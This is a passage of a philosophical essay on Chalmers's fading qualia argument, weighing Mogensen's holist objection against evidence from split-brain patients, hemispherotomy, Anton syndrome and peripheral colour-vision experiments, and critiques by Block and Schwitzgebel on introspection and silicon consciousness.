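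It is hard to see how anyone could find out which description is right. If asked with words or pictures, each hemisphere would report a headache and one object, whether the patient had one headache or two. We can't tell how many pains there are by counting active brain areas either. De Haan and colleagues mention a study in which painful stimulation of one hand activated a sensory area in both hemispheres of split-brain patients. A supporter of two streams could take this as evidence of two pains, but a single pain can also involve activity in both hemispheres of an ordinary brain.

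BT's hemispheres work together through about a centimetre of remaining fibres. If a surgeon cut those fibres one at a time, his behaviour would presumably go from unified to divided, perhaps abruptly once too few were left. A holist who expects a clear answer would then face the further difficulty of saying when one whole became two. Mogensen could say that at some of these stages it is indeterminate how many total states there are, just as he says it is indeterminate whether Joe has any. This would avoid partial unity, but someone who accepts partial unity could describe the same stages without appealing to vagueness.

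Bayne has proposed a third account, on which a split-brain patient has a single stream of consciousness that switches between hemispheres. At any moment only one hemisphere supports experience, and the patient's attention and the task determine which. An experiment by Jerre Levy, Colwyn Trevarthen and Sperry fits this account, because a single hemisphere seemed to control each answer. Patients saw pictures that joined half of one face to half of another. When they had to name the face, their answers mostly followed the half on the right. When they had to match it to another picture, they mostly followed the half on the left, whichever hand they used.

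On Bayne's account, everything the patient experiences at one time is unified, so it fits holism best. Its main problem is that both hemispheres can sometimes perform a task at once, such as each searching for a target on its own side. Bayne has to say that at least one of the searches is unconscious. This isn't absurd, since healthy brains also do many things unconsciously in parallel, but the hemisphere searching unconsciously may be doing the same kind of work it does consciously a moment later.

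Theories of consciousness also differ on whether a split-brain patient's consciousness is divided. According to de Haan and colleagues, workspace theory seems to imply two streams, because each hemisphere has its own prefrontal hub. Integrated information theory also implies two, because far more integration remains within each hemisphere than between them. Lamme's recurrent processing theory allows the patient to have one mind, because it doesn't require conscious information to be integrated. By "one mind", de Haan and colleagues mean that all the experiences belong to one subject. This is compatible with atomism, the view Lamme's theory suits best, because the experiences could belong to one subject without forming a single overall experience. In that case the unity thesis would be false.

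The reviewers agree that the evidence can't yet settle whether a split-brain patient has one stream of consciousness or two. They suggest asking patients to silently choose one of four options by imagining a different thing for each, and then reading the choice from each hemisphere with a scanner. If the hemispheres regularly chose differently, that would be strong evidence against a unified mind. It wouldn't rule out partial unity, because the hemispheres might still share some experiences, such as a headache.

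Even if split-brain patients have two streams of consciousness, each stream belongs to half a cortex that integrates sight, touch and thought, with help from structures deeper in the brain. Half a cortex is much larger than the local regions that interest atomists. Still, the operation is a partial precedent for one odd consequence of Mogensen's view, that disconnecting part of a system can give the remaining neurons an experience of their own. On the two-stream account, neither hemisphere had a separate experience before the cut, and each has one afterwards. But the hemispheres previously belonged to a larger pattern that was itself conscious, whereas Joe's remaining neurons belong to a pattern that may not be. Split-brain patients don't show why belonging to such a pattern should stop the neurons from producing an experience.

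### Cortex cut off from the rest of the brain

Hemispherotomy goes much further than split-brain surgery. Surgeons disconnect a diseased hemisphere, or a large part of one, from the other hemisphere and from the structures below it, but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. The patient, usually a child, goes on living and talking with the other hemisphere. The disconnected cortex receives almost no signals from the senses and can't control any movement. In 2020, Bayne, Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini asked whether such tissue might be an "island of awareness", perhaps with dreamlike experiences that nobody could ever report.

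All three later contributed to the first study of electrical activity in the isolated cortex of awake patients. In *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025) compared scalp recordings from ten children before and after surgery. The surgery disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven children and a large region at the back of one hemisphere in the other three. Between about seven months and three years after the operation, large slow waves dominated the isolated cortex even though the children were awake.

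The researchers also measured how steeply the signal's strength fell from slow to fast frequencies. The fall is steeper in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in wakefulness. After surgery it became steeper in the isolated cortex of all ten children, reaching values typical of the two deeper stages of non-REM sleep (sleep without rapid eye movements) in a comparison group of 44 healthy children. The signal from the connected hemisphere resembled that of wakefulness. But the isolated cortex's waves were smaller and slower than those of normal deep sleep, and it lacked spindles, the short bursts of faster activity that depend on the thalamus.

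Colombo and colleagues take this as provisional evidence that awareness in the isolated cortex is absent or reduced. They are right to be cautious. In studies that repeatedly woke people from this general kind of sleep, they reported dreams on 12 to 45 per cent of awakenings. People with Angelman syndrome, a rare genetic condition, can be awake and conscious despite strong slow waves. Scalp electrodes can also miss small areas that behave differently from their surroundings.

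Brain scans have given a more mixed picture. For *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (2020), Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues scanned two children and found that the isolated hemisphere had kept much of its network organisation despite reduced blood flow. But a program trained to tell minimally conscious patients from unresponsive ones rated the isolated hemisphere as less likely than the connected one to belong to the minimally conscious group. The program was trained on patients with very different injuries, so this is weak evidence about what the isolated hemisphere experiences, if anything. One child's scans also showed coordinated activity between areas that the surgeons had separated, which the researchers attributed to a shared blood supply.

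Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, studied a larger group of 26 patients and 24 healthy people. They looked for the default-mode network, a set of brain regions that become more active when people daydream or remember. In the eight patients whose isolated hemisphere was intact enough to analyse, the main connections within the network survived, but the usual opposition between this network and other regions was weaker than in healthy people. Bauer and colleagues call the network necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. Its necessity is open to doubt because, as Colombo and colleagues point out, psychedelic drugs can disrupt the network while people are having vivid experiences. The network can also survive in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, so its presence is compatible with the slow waves.

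In these patients, part of the brain continues to work without the rest, which seems to offer a test of neural holism that healthy volunteers can't. If the isolated part has no experience, that seems to support holism, but localists can explain it too. The slow waves probably result from the loss of input from the brainstem and thalamus, which keep the cortex awake. The connected hemisphere had also lost its links with the other side, and its activity didn't slow significantly. Localists already accept that cortex needs this background support, so they can agree that isolated cortex is unconscious and still say that a small region would be conscious if something kept it awake.

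The opposite result wouldn't refute holism either. A hemisphere contains areas for several senses and for memory, so if it were dreaming, its dream could be a complete experience. Testing neural holism requires isolating a single region, which is far smaller than a hemisphere. Joe's auditory neurons, unlike isolated cortex, have brainstem support, because the surgeons in the thought experiment keep every part of his brain working normally. The recordings therefore give a biological theorist little reason to doubt that Joe would still hear the crowd.

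### People who are blind and say they can see

If Joe loses his visual experience but keeps his hearing, he will go on insisting that he sees the players' uniforms. Something similar happens in Anton syndrome, in which people blinded by brain damage deny that they are blind. They may walk into furniture, describe things that aren't there, and blame poor lighting for their mistakes. The syndrome is named after Gabriel Anton, who described a patient, Ursula Mercz, in 1899. She seemed unaware that she had lost her sight, although she knew she had trouble finding words and was upset about it.

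Chalmers accepts that patients with Anton syndrome probably have no visual experiences even though they believe they do, but he replies that they aren't fully rational. Once the processes that form a person's beliefs have broken down, he says, "anything goes", and the person might equally believe that he is Napoleon. Joe, by contrast, reasons well, talks sensibly and doesn't make up explanations. The introspective accuracy premise covers only rational beings, so Chalmers doesn't count Anton syndrome as an exception to it.

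Mogensen thinks more needs to be said, and asks in a footnote why the mere possibility of Joe's unnoticed blindness should be much harder to accept than the fact that Anton syndrome exists. The syndrome shows that the laws of nature allow a person to be conscious and badly wrong about whether he is seeing. The remaining question is whether this can happen only when the person's reasoning has broken down.

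Ursula Mercz's case suggests that the breakdown can be fairly narrow, since she recognised one of her problems but not the other. Someone like this is unreasonable about her sight but won't believe just anything. Chalmers could say that even a narrow fault in how the brain monitors vision is a fault, and that Joe has none. (Block disputes whether Joe's processes count as free of pathology.) But he needs some sign of the fault other than the false belief. If being wrong about one's experience were enough to make a person irrational, no case could count against his premise.

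Patients with Anton syndrome ignore overwhelming evidence that they can't see, such as collisions and failed tests. Joe has no such evidence to ignore, because he catches the ball, reads the scoreboard and passes every eye test. His belief is therefore more reasonable than theirs, but his situation is stranger, because nothing that he or anyone else could observe would correct him. A biological theorist can use Anton syndrome to show that people's judgements can fail to match their experience, but not that this can happen in someone whose abilities are all intact.

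The patients also may not be wrong about their experience. In 1995, Georg Goldenberg and colleagues described a patient, H.S., whose strokes had destroyed nearly all of the primary visual cortex. H.S. denied being blind and still did well on tests of visual imagery. Goldenberg's team suggested that the patient was mistaking mental images for sight. If so, H.S., like someone dreaming, was right to report visual experiences and wrong only about where they came from.

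Other patients may have no imagery and make up answers when asked what they see. Tests of imagery can't easily separate the two groups, because a person might answer questions about the shape of a letter from stored knowledge without picturing it. If most patients with Anton syndrome have vivid imagery, the syndrome is a poor precedent for Joe. The surgeons have replaced all the neurons that encode visual information, presumably including any he would need for imagery, so on a biological theory he has no visual images to mistake for sight.

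## Whether the case against holism also weakens the replacement argument

Mogensen argues that refuting phenomenal holism may not save the replacement argument from his objection. If holism is true, a biological theorist can say that it becomes indeterminate whether Joe has any experience, and nobody in the series has to be wrong about how things look. If holism is false, this may well be because a localist theory is true. On such a theory, the activity that produces an experience need not reach the systems a person uses to describe it. Localist theories therefore suggest that introspection can fail to match experience even in healthy people, which casts doubt on the introspective accuracy premise.

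The first half of this dilemma applies to Chalmers, who accepts holism with some caveats, and the second to philosophers who reject holism. Those philosophers can use the replacement argument only if their reasons for rejecting holism don't undermine the premise. Mogensen allows that there may be a way to avoid the dilemma, and mentions Lee's argument as one that doesn't rely on a localist theory.

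The dilemma is about evidence, since the claim that holism is false does not by itself imply anything about introspection. Suppose a reader thinks holism is as likely to be true as false, and is 90 per cent confident of the premise whether or not holism is true. The chance that holism is false and the premise true is then 45 per cent. Now suppose that four-fifths of the probability she gives to holism being false goes to localist theories, and that she would be only 50 per cent confident of the premise if one of them were true. The chance falls to 29 per cent (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9). The numbers are invented, but the example shows that the second half of the dilemma depends on how much localist theories would lower confidence in the premise.

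### Experience without report, and the reverse

Ned Block's best-known evidence that people experience more than they can report comes from Sperling's experiments. People who were briefly shown a grid of letters could name only a few of them, but if a tone after the flash picked out one row, they could name most of that row. Block thinks they consciously saw nearly all the letters, but that the system for holding and reporting them has room for only a few. In 2003, Rogier Landman, Henk Spekreijse and Victor Lamme found that a cue gave a similar advantage with rectangles, even when it came more than a second after the display had gone. This fits a localist theory well, because the visual cortex could produce a detailed experience even if other parts of the brain could hold and report only some of it.

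Other researchers think people experienced only a few characters and a rough impression of the rest. On this view, unconscious information about the whole grid lasted long enough for the tone to bring one row into consciousness. *Color diversity judgments in peripheral vision* explains that experiments like Sperling's suggest that perception is rich, while studies in which people miss changes and objects suggest that it is sparse. One compromise is that people perceive a summary of what they aren't attending to, such as its general range of colours.

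Even perceiving a summary might require attention. In 2014, Zohar Bronfman and colleagues reported that people who had to remember letters from one row could also judge how varied the colours in the other rows were, without remembering the letters any less well. They took this to show that people experience colours outside the focus of attention. But *Color diversity judgments in peripheral vision* presents evidence against the idea that the colour judgments leave memory for the letters unimpaired.

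If Block is right about Sperling's participants, they experienced letters that they couldn't name. Joe, by contrast, describes brilliant uniforms that he doesn't experience. A limit on how much people can report explains why the participants left letters out, but not why Joe would describe experiences he isn't having.

People in these experiments tend to say that they saw all or nearly all of the letters. On Block's reading, which supports localist theories, they are right about what they saw and fail only in being unable to list the letters. If experience is sparse, they were wrong to think they saw so much, which is closer to Joe's mistake.

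As Chalmers words it, the premise also concerns only what people are *capable* of judging. Sperling's participants could have reported any row if the tone had directed them to it in time. A better counterexample would be an experience that its subject couldn't discover however hard she attended. Localist theories seem to allow such experiences, since feedback within the visual cortex might continue without ever affecting thought or speech.

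In a July 2025 post, Schwitzgebel makes a similar comparison. Workspace theories suggest that people can normally report their experiences, but this is less clear on theories like Lamme's. Integrated information theory suggests that a great deal of experience is too simple for anyone to introspect. Schwitzgebel adds that researchers who rely on introspection to choose between theories risk ruling out those on which some experience can't be introspected. So the fact that nobody can point to an undetectable experience of their own is poor evidence that there are none.

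None of this shows that people report experiences they lack, but localist theories make such reports easier to explain. On a localist theory, activity in Joe's visual cortex would normally be his experience of the uniforms, and it would cause his judgement by affecting other parts of his brain. Chips that sent the same signals to those parts would cause the same judgement, even if they didn't produce the experience.

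Mogensen is right to say that localist theories "strongly suggest the possibility" of such a separation, because they describe how a false report could come about. But they don't provide a case in which a healthy person makes one.

### When colour disappears from the edges of vision

Research on peripheral vision might provide such a case. Most people would probably say that they see colour all the way to the edges of their visual field. In *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*, Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020) tested how much of that colour could be removed without people noticing. The 160 participants wore virtual-reality headsets that tracked their eyes, and looked around filmed scenes such as a symphony rehearsal or dancers in a street. They had no other task, so that they would direct their attention as they do in everyday life.

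Each person saw five scenes for 20 seconds each. One scene stayed in full colour for seven seconds. Over the next five seconds, it turned grey everywhere except in a circle that stayed centred on wherever the person was looking, and it remained like that for the last eight seconds. The researchers then asked a series of questions to find out whether the person had noticed. Each group of 40 people had a circle of a different size.

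| Radius of the coloured circle | People who didn't notice the change |
|---|---|
| 10° | 30% |
| 17.5° | 50% |
| 25° | 65% |
| 32.5° | 83% |

The smallest circle covered less than 5 per cent of the visual field, with a radius of about 10 centimetres at arm's length. Afterwards, the researchers put people back in the scene and told them what had happened. Everyone could now see the grey clearly, so their eyes were capable of detecting the change, and they were astonished to have missed it. Other studies have found that people see colour nearly as well away from the centre of vision as at the centre, if the object is large enough.

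In a second experiment, 20 people watched for the loss of colour and pressed a button when they noticed it. The colour took four seconds to fade, was absent for one second, and returned over the next two. The researchers adjusted the size of the circle until people detected the change about half the time, which happened at a radius of about 37.5 degrees. A circle of that size still covers less than a third of what people can see in everyday life.

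Cohen and colleagues conclude that people's sense of living in a richly coloured visual world is largely wrong. If so, healthy people routinely believe they have colour experiences that they don't have, and Joe is making a much larger version of the same mistake.

But the participants may have gone on experiencing colour at the edges. Robertson told Medical Xpress (2020) that the brain is probably "filling-in much of our perceptual experience". On this account, their experience was still colourful when the display turned grey, so they were mistaken only about the display. On a biological theory, Joe is different, because the silicon in his visual system can't fill in any experience of colour.

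The review *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?* leaves open whether the brain constantly fills in what lies outside the centre of vision or does so only when the information is relevant to behaviour. It is also unknown which features memory can supply. *What is visible across the visual field?* points out that weaker sensitivity at the edges doesn't show that peripheral vision can't represent colour the way central vision does. These points don't settle what the participants experienced.

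*Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision* (Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues, 2026), a small follow-up study, examined the role of memory. Twelve people studied five scenes in virtual reality. Before turning their heads towards part of a scene, six saw a neighbouring part of it and six saw plain grey. The part they turned to then appeared in colour only within a central circle with a radius of 25 degrees. Those who had seen a neighbouring part noticed the missing colour on 33 per cent of trials, and those who had seen grey never did.

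Zivsak and colleagues suggest that memory helps create the impression of a richly coloured world. But if memory simply added the missing colour to people's experience, the first group should have been less likely to notice its absence. The result fits better with the idea that people who expect colour notice sooner when it is missing. With only six people in each group, it is weak evidence for either idea.

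Alternatively, the participants in the 2020 study may have experienced grey at the edges without noticing it, which would be another case of experience without report. The researchers asked about the change only after the scene had ended, and someone who fails to notice that colour has gone hasn't necessarily judged that it is still there.

The study's first experiment also falls outside the premise, which makes an exception for distraction. People were attending to the orchestra or the dancers, and they saw the grey as soon as they attended to the edges. Joe, by contrast, will still be wrong however long he stares at a uniform. The second experiment is a closer match because people were watching for the change, but the change was a brief loss of colour at the limits of what they could detect.

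Schwitzgebel has long argued that introspection is unreliable, but he accepts that it can reliably reveal an intense headache or a bright red shape near the centre of the visual field. He thinks it is much less reliable about experiences a person isn't attending to. Chalmers can therefore restrict the premise to strong experiences that have the subject's full attention. This restricted premise is compatible with everything Cohen and colleagues found, and it still applies to Joe, who is wrong about a throbbing headache and the bright uniforms in front of him.

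### Whether Joe is free of pathology

Two other objections would apply even to the restricted premise. The first comes from Block. Chalmers distinguishes Joe from patients with Anton syndrome by saying that Joe has no "functional pathology", because his processes work exactly as well as Dave's. According to Mogensen, Block replies that the processes Joe uses to introspect are misfiring completely, and that this is a pathology on any natural understanding of the word. Block thinks it begs the question to say that two systems with the same functional organisation must be equally healthy, since a biological theorist believes that the material matters too.

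If someone replaced the sensor in a car's fuel tank with a device that always signals a full tank, the gauge on the dashboard would still respond correctly to the signals it received. A mechanic who tested only the gauge would find nothing wrong with it, but a driver with an empty tank would say that the car's system for measuring fuel was broken. Similarly, Joe's judgements respond to their inputs exactly as Dave's do, but Block can still say that Joe's introspection is broken because it no longer reveals what Joe is experiencing.

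Mogensen agrees that Chalmers needs to state his assumptions about introspection more clearly and support them better. But he thinks something bizarre is going on in Joe's case, and says he wouldn't be surprised if someone found a way to repair the argument.

One repair would be to avoid the word "pathology". When people are badly wrong about strong experiences they are attending to, as they may be in Anton syndrome, their minds also work differently in some other way. A defender of the replacement argument could generalise from such cases and say that massive errors about experience always come with a difference in functioning. Joe would be the only exception. This version doesn't define health in terms of function, so it doesn't beg the question in the way Block describes.

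The evidence comes only from people with brains made of neurons. People whose brains function normally may judge their experience well because of that functioning, or because it occurs in nerve tissue that produces the experience. Human cases can't show which explanation is right. Schwitzgebel raises a similar problem for theories of consciousness in general. If scientists found a feature that always accompanies consciousness in humans, they still wouldn't know whether it was enough for consciousness in a being that lacked some of our other features.

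*An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* approvingly quotes Block's remark that familiar cases "provide no precedent for such massive unreliability". Block concedes little to Chalmers here, because Joe's condition is also unprecedented. Surgeons have never replaced half of someone's brain with equivalent chips, so the lack of such errors in the past is weak evidence about what would happen if they did.

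### Why a sceptic about silicon should trust Joe

The second objection began as a criticism of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who proposed a "Chip Test" for consciousness in silicon. In the test, a person tries chips in place of small parts of her brain and introspects to check whether any experience is missing. If the replacements continue until her whole brain is silicon and she never notices a loss, this counts as good evidence under the test that silicon can support experience.

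In *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020) argue that the test has an "audience problem". It is meant for people who worry that an all-silicon copy of a person might claim to be conscious without being so. But people who don't trust the copy's claims have no clear reason to trust those of someone whose brain is mostly silicon, and people who don't share the worry don't need the test.

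The problem arises whether or not introspection can be mistaken. Some philosophers think that a genuine introspective judgement contains the experience it is about, and so can't be wrong about whether that experience is there. On this view, an all-silicon copy without experience only appears to introspect, so a sceptic will wonder whether a part-silicon person is really introspecting. Others think introspection is a fallible process that gathers information about experience, so the sceptic will wonder whether it is still accurate after surgeons have replaced some of the parts it gathers information from. According to Udell and Schwitzgebel, replacing the neurons in small steps doesn't remove the doubt, since it can be easier to slide gradually into an error than to make it all at once.

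They illustrate how the error could arise with a deliberately simple model of introspection. In this model, one part of the brain, the introspection module, detects what a person is experiencing by querying other regions. One of those regions normally produces the experience of thirst. Surgeons replace it with a chip that responds to every signal as the old tissue would have. The module's query still gets the usual reply, and the person sincerely says that she still feels thirsty. She would say this whether or not the chip produced any experience.

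In *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, Schwitzgebel extends the criticism to the replacement argument. The argument is meant for people who are undecided about whether Robot is conscious, so they can't begin by trusting what Robot says. They do trust Dave, and could extend that trust forwards along the series to Joe, or extend their doubts about Robot back to him. Schwitzgebel sees no reason to prefer the first option. He also thinks it would be unsurprising if Joe were wrong about his own experience, because the chips send the rest of his brain the same signals whether or not experience is present. Similarly, someone with excellent eyesight would be wrong about the color of a red tree if a device in front of it turned all the red light green.

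Chalmers can reply that he uses Joe differently from the way Schneider uses her test subject. Schneider treats the subject's reports as evidence about silicon. Chalmers supposes that Joe's experience has faded, and claims that no conscious, rational being would be so wrong about its experience. Robot isn't a counterexample to this claim, because if Robot has no experience, there is "nobody in there to be wrong". Joe is conscious, so Chalmers has a reason to treat him differently from Robot.

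This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't explain why being conscious would make Joe's judgements accurate. The same processes lead Joe and Robot to describe the uniforms. If those processes can produce a false description in Robot, who has no experience, it is hard to see how a faint experience of pink would correct them in Joe.

In his discussion of dancing qualia, Chalmers imagines actually carrying out a replacement experiment on himself, and predicts he would report that his experience had stayed the same throughout. He thinks this evidence for organisational invariance would be "hard to seriously dispute", though not a proof. Udell and Schwitzgebel's objection is a good reason to dispute it. Someone who thinks that silicon can't support experience predicts the same report, so hearing it shouldn't change anyone's mind.

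The model with the introspection module suits atomism better than holism. It treats thirst as belonging to one region of the brain, so a chip could remove the thirst and leave the rest of the person's experience as it was. A holist who thinks that experience is a single brain-wide pattern wouldn't describe the case this way. But a biological theorist who rejects holism, even for reasons unrelated to localist theories, can use the model to explain why Joe believes that he sees the uniforms after surgeons have replaced his visual neurons. The neurons he uses for judging are still there, and they receive the same signals as before.

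Schwitzgebel doesn't conclude that silicon systems can't be conscious. In *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* (2025), he defends a different argument, developed with Jeremy Pober. If the universe contains many species that can plan, talk and cooperate as people do, it would be a suspicious coincidence if humans were among the few made of the right material for consciousness. This argument doesn't depend on introspection during a replacement. It also supports a weaker conclusion than organisational invariance, since a species could be conscious without its members sharing the experiences of their functional isomorphs.

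### Scepticism about ordinary experience

Chalmers can also respond to both Block and Schwitzgebel by asking what their view implies about everyone else. If a person's experience could change greatly without her noticing, everyone's experience might be changing that way now. The chemistry of neurons is always changing while their function stays much the same. Natural selection acts on what neurons do, so it gives us no reason to expect their other properties to stay fixed. Most people dismiss this worry because they assume they would notice such large changes, but anyone who gives up that assumption in Joe's case can't rely on it in their own.

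This makes the premise harder to reject, but more so for some biological theorists than for others. A theorist might hold that experience requires nerve tissue and that its character depends on how that tissue is organised. A neuron is still a neuron after ordinary chemical changes, so she has no reason to think that her own experience is constantly changing. She can also answer Chalmers, who says that the only principled place to draw a line is at the level of function, by drawing one between nerve tissue and other materials. A theorist who ties the experience of red to a specific chemical property of neurons has a harder task, because she must explain why variation in that property, between people or in one person over time, doesn't produce unnoticed differences in how red things look.

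The first theorist can also explain why her own introspection is reliable when Joe's is not. Her experience of red is part of what causes her to judge that she sees red, whereas in Joe a chip has taken over that causal role. This explanation assumes that the biological theory is true, which is legitimate because the replacement argument is supposed to show that the theory has incredible consequences on its own terms. A functionalist can still object that the theory requires two different explanations of identical judgements. Schwitzgebel agrees that treating Dave, Joe and Robot alike would be more elegant, but he doubts that this would persuade someone who already suspects that nature isn't so elegant.

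### Reasons against holism and their effect on the premise

A defender of the replacement argument needs a reason to reject holism that doesn't also cast doubt on the introspective accuracy premise. The table compares the main candidates. The last column shows whether each reason itself counts against the premise, leaving aside the objections from Block and from Udell and Schwitzgebel.

| Reason for rejecting holism | Does it refute the claim Mogensen needs? | Does it damage the premise? |
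|---|---|---|
| Localist theories of the brain, such as Lamme's | Yes, if one of them is true, but the experiments don't settle this | To some extent. They allow experience that people can't report, and they separate experience from the processes that judge it |
| Dainton's examples, such as a colour that looks the same after a buzzing sound starts | No, they count against Sprigge's stronger claim | No, they depend on introspection being accurate |
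| Objections to the argument from unity | No, they only remove a reason for accepting holism | No |
| Lee's argument against a holistic field of awareness | Only if it shows that parts of an experience can be *conscious* independently | No |
| Workspace theory, read as Lee reads it | Yes, if the theory is true and his reading is right | No, because information that becomes conscious is also available for report |
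| Partial unity in split-brain patients | It refutes his claim as he defines it, but a relaxed version survives | Hardly, because the premise doesn't cover people with impaired brains |

Split-brain patients don't give the defender a sufficient reply, because even if their consciousness is only partially unified, Mogensen can use the relaxed version of his claim, which is enough to deny that Joe's remaining neurons produce experiences by themselves.

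Lee's argument doesn't challenge the premise, and Mogensen thinks it doesn't refute his own, weaker version of holism. The objections to the argument from unity don't refute holism either, but they weaken his support for it. A biological theorist who has no good reason to believe in holism can't be confident that the holist reply works. But a defender of the replacement argument can't be confident that the reply fails, and so can't claim to have shown that biological theories have incredible consequences.

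The workspace theory is the most promising option. On Lee's reading, it implies that neural holism is false. It also predicts that healthy people will usually be right about what they are experiencing, because whatever is conscious is available for speech and reasoning. Unlike Lamme's theory, it gives no independent reason to think that ordinary people's introspection fails to match their experience.

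However, on this theory it is harder to construct a Joe who clearly hears the crowd while wrongly believing that he sees the players. The neurons that broadcast information to the rest of the brain presumably carry information about sights as well as sounds. If surgeons replace the visual areas but leave those neurons alone, the neurons will still broadcast what the chips encode. A biological theorist could then say that Joe does see the uniforms, so Joe is not mistaken. If the surgeons replace the broadcasting neurons too, Joe may lose his experience of sound along with his experience of colour.

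To get that result, the defender would have to add that visual information is conscious only if neurons both encode it in the visual areas and broadcast it. Dehaene's account gives this claim some support, since the self-sustaining activity that he thinks makes something conscious includes sensory areas as well as the frontal and parietal lobes. But the claim is an extra assumption, and a biological theorist who accepts workspace theory could reject it.

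The defender would also have to show that workspace theory is true and that Lee reads it correctly. The Cogitate Consortium's results went against some of the theory's predictions, and Bayne reads it as a holist theory. Even if the defender succeeded, Schwitzgebel could ask why someone who distrusts Robot's reports should be sure that Joe isn't making the same mistake.
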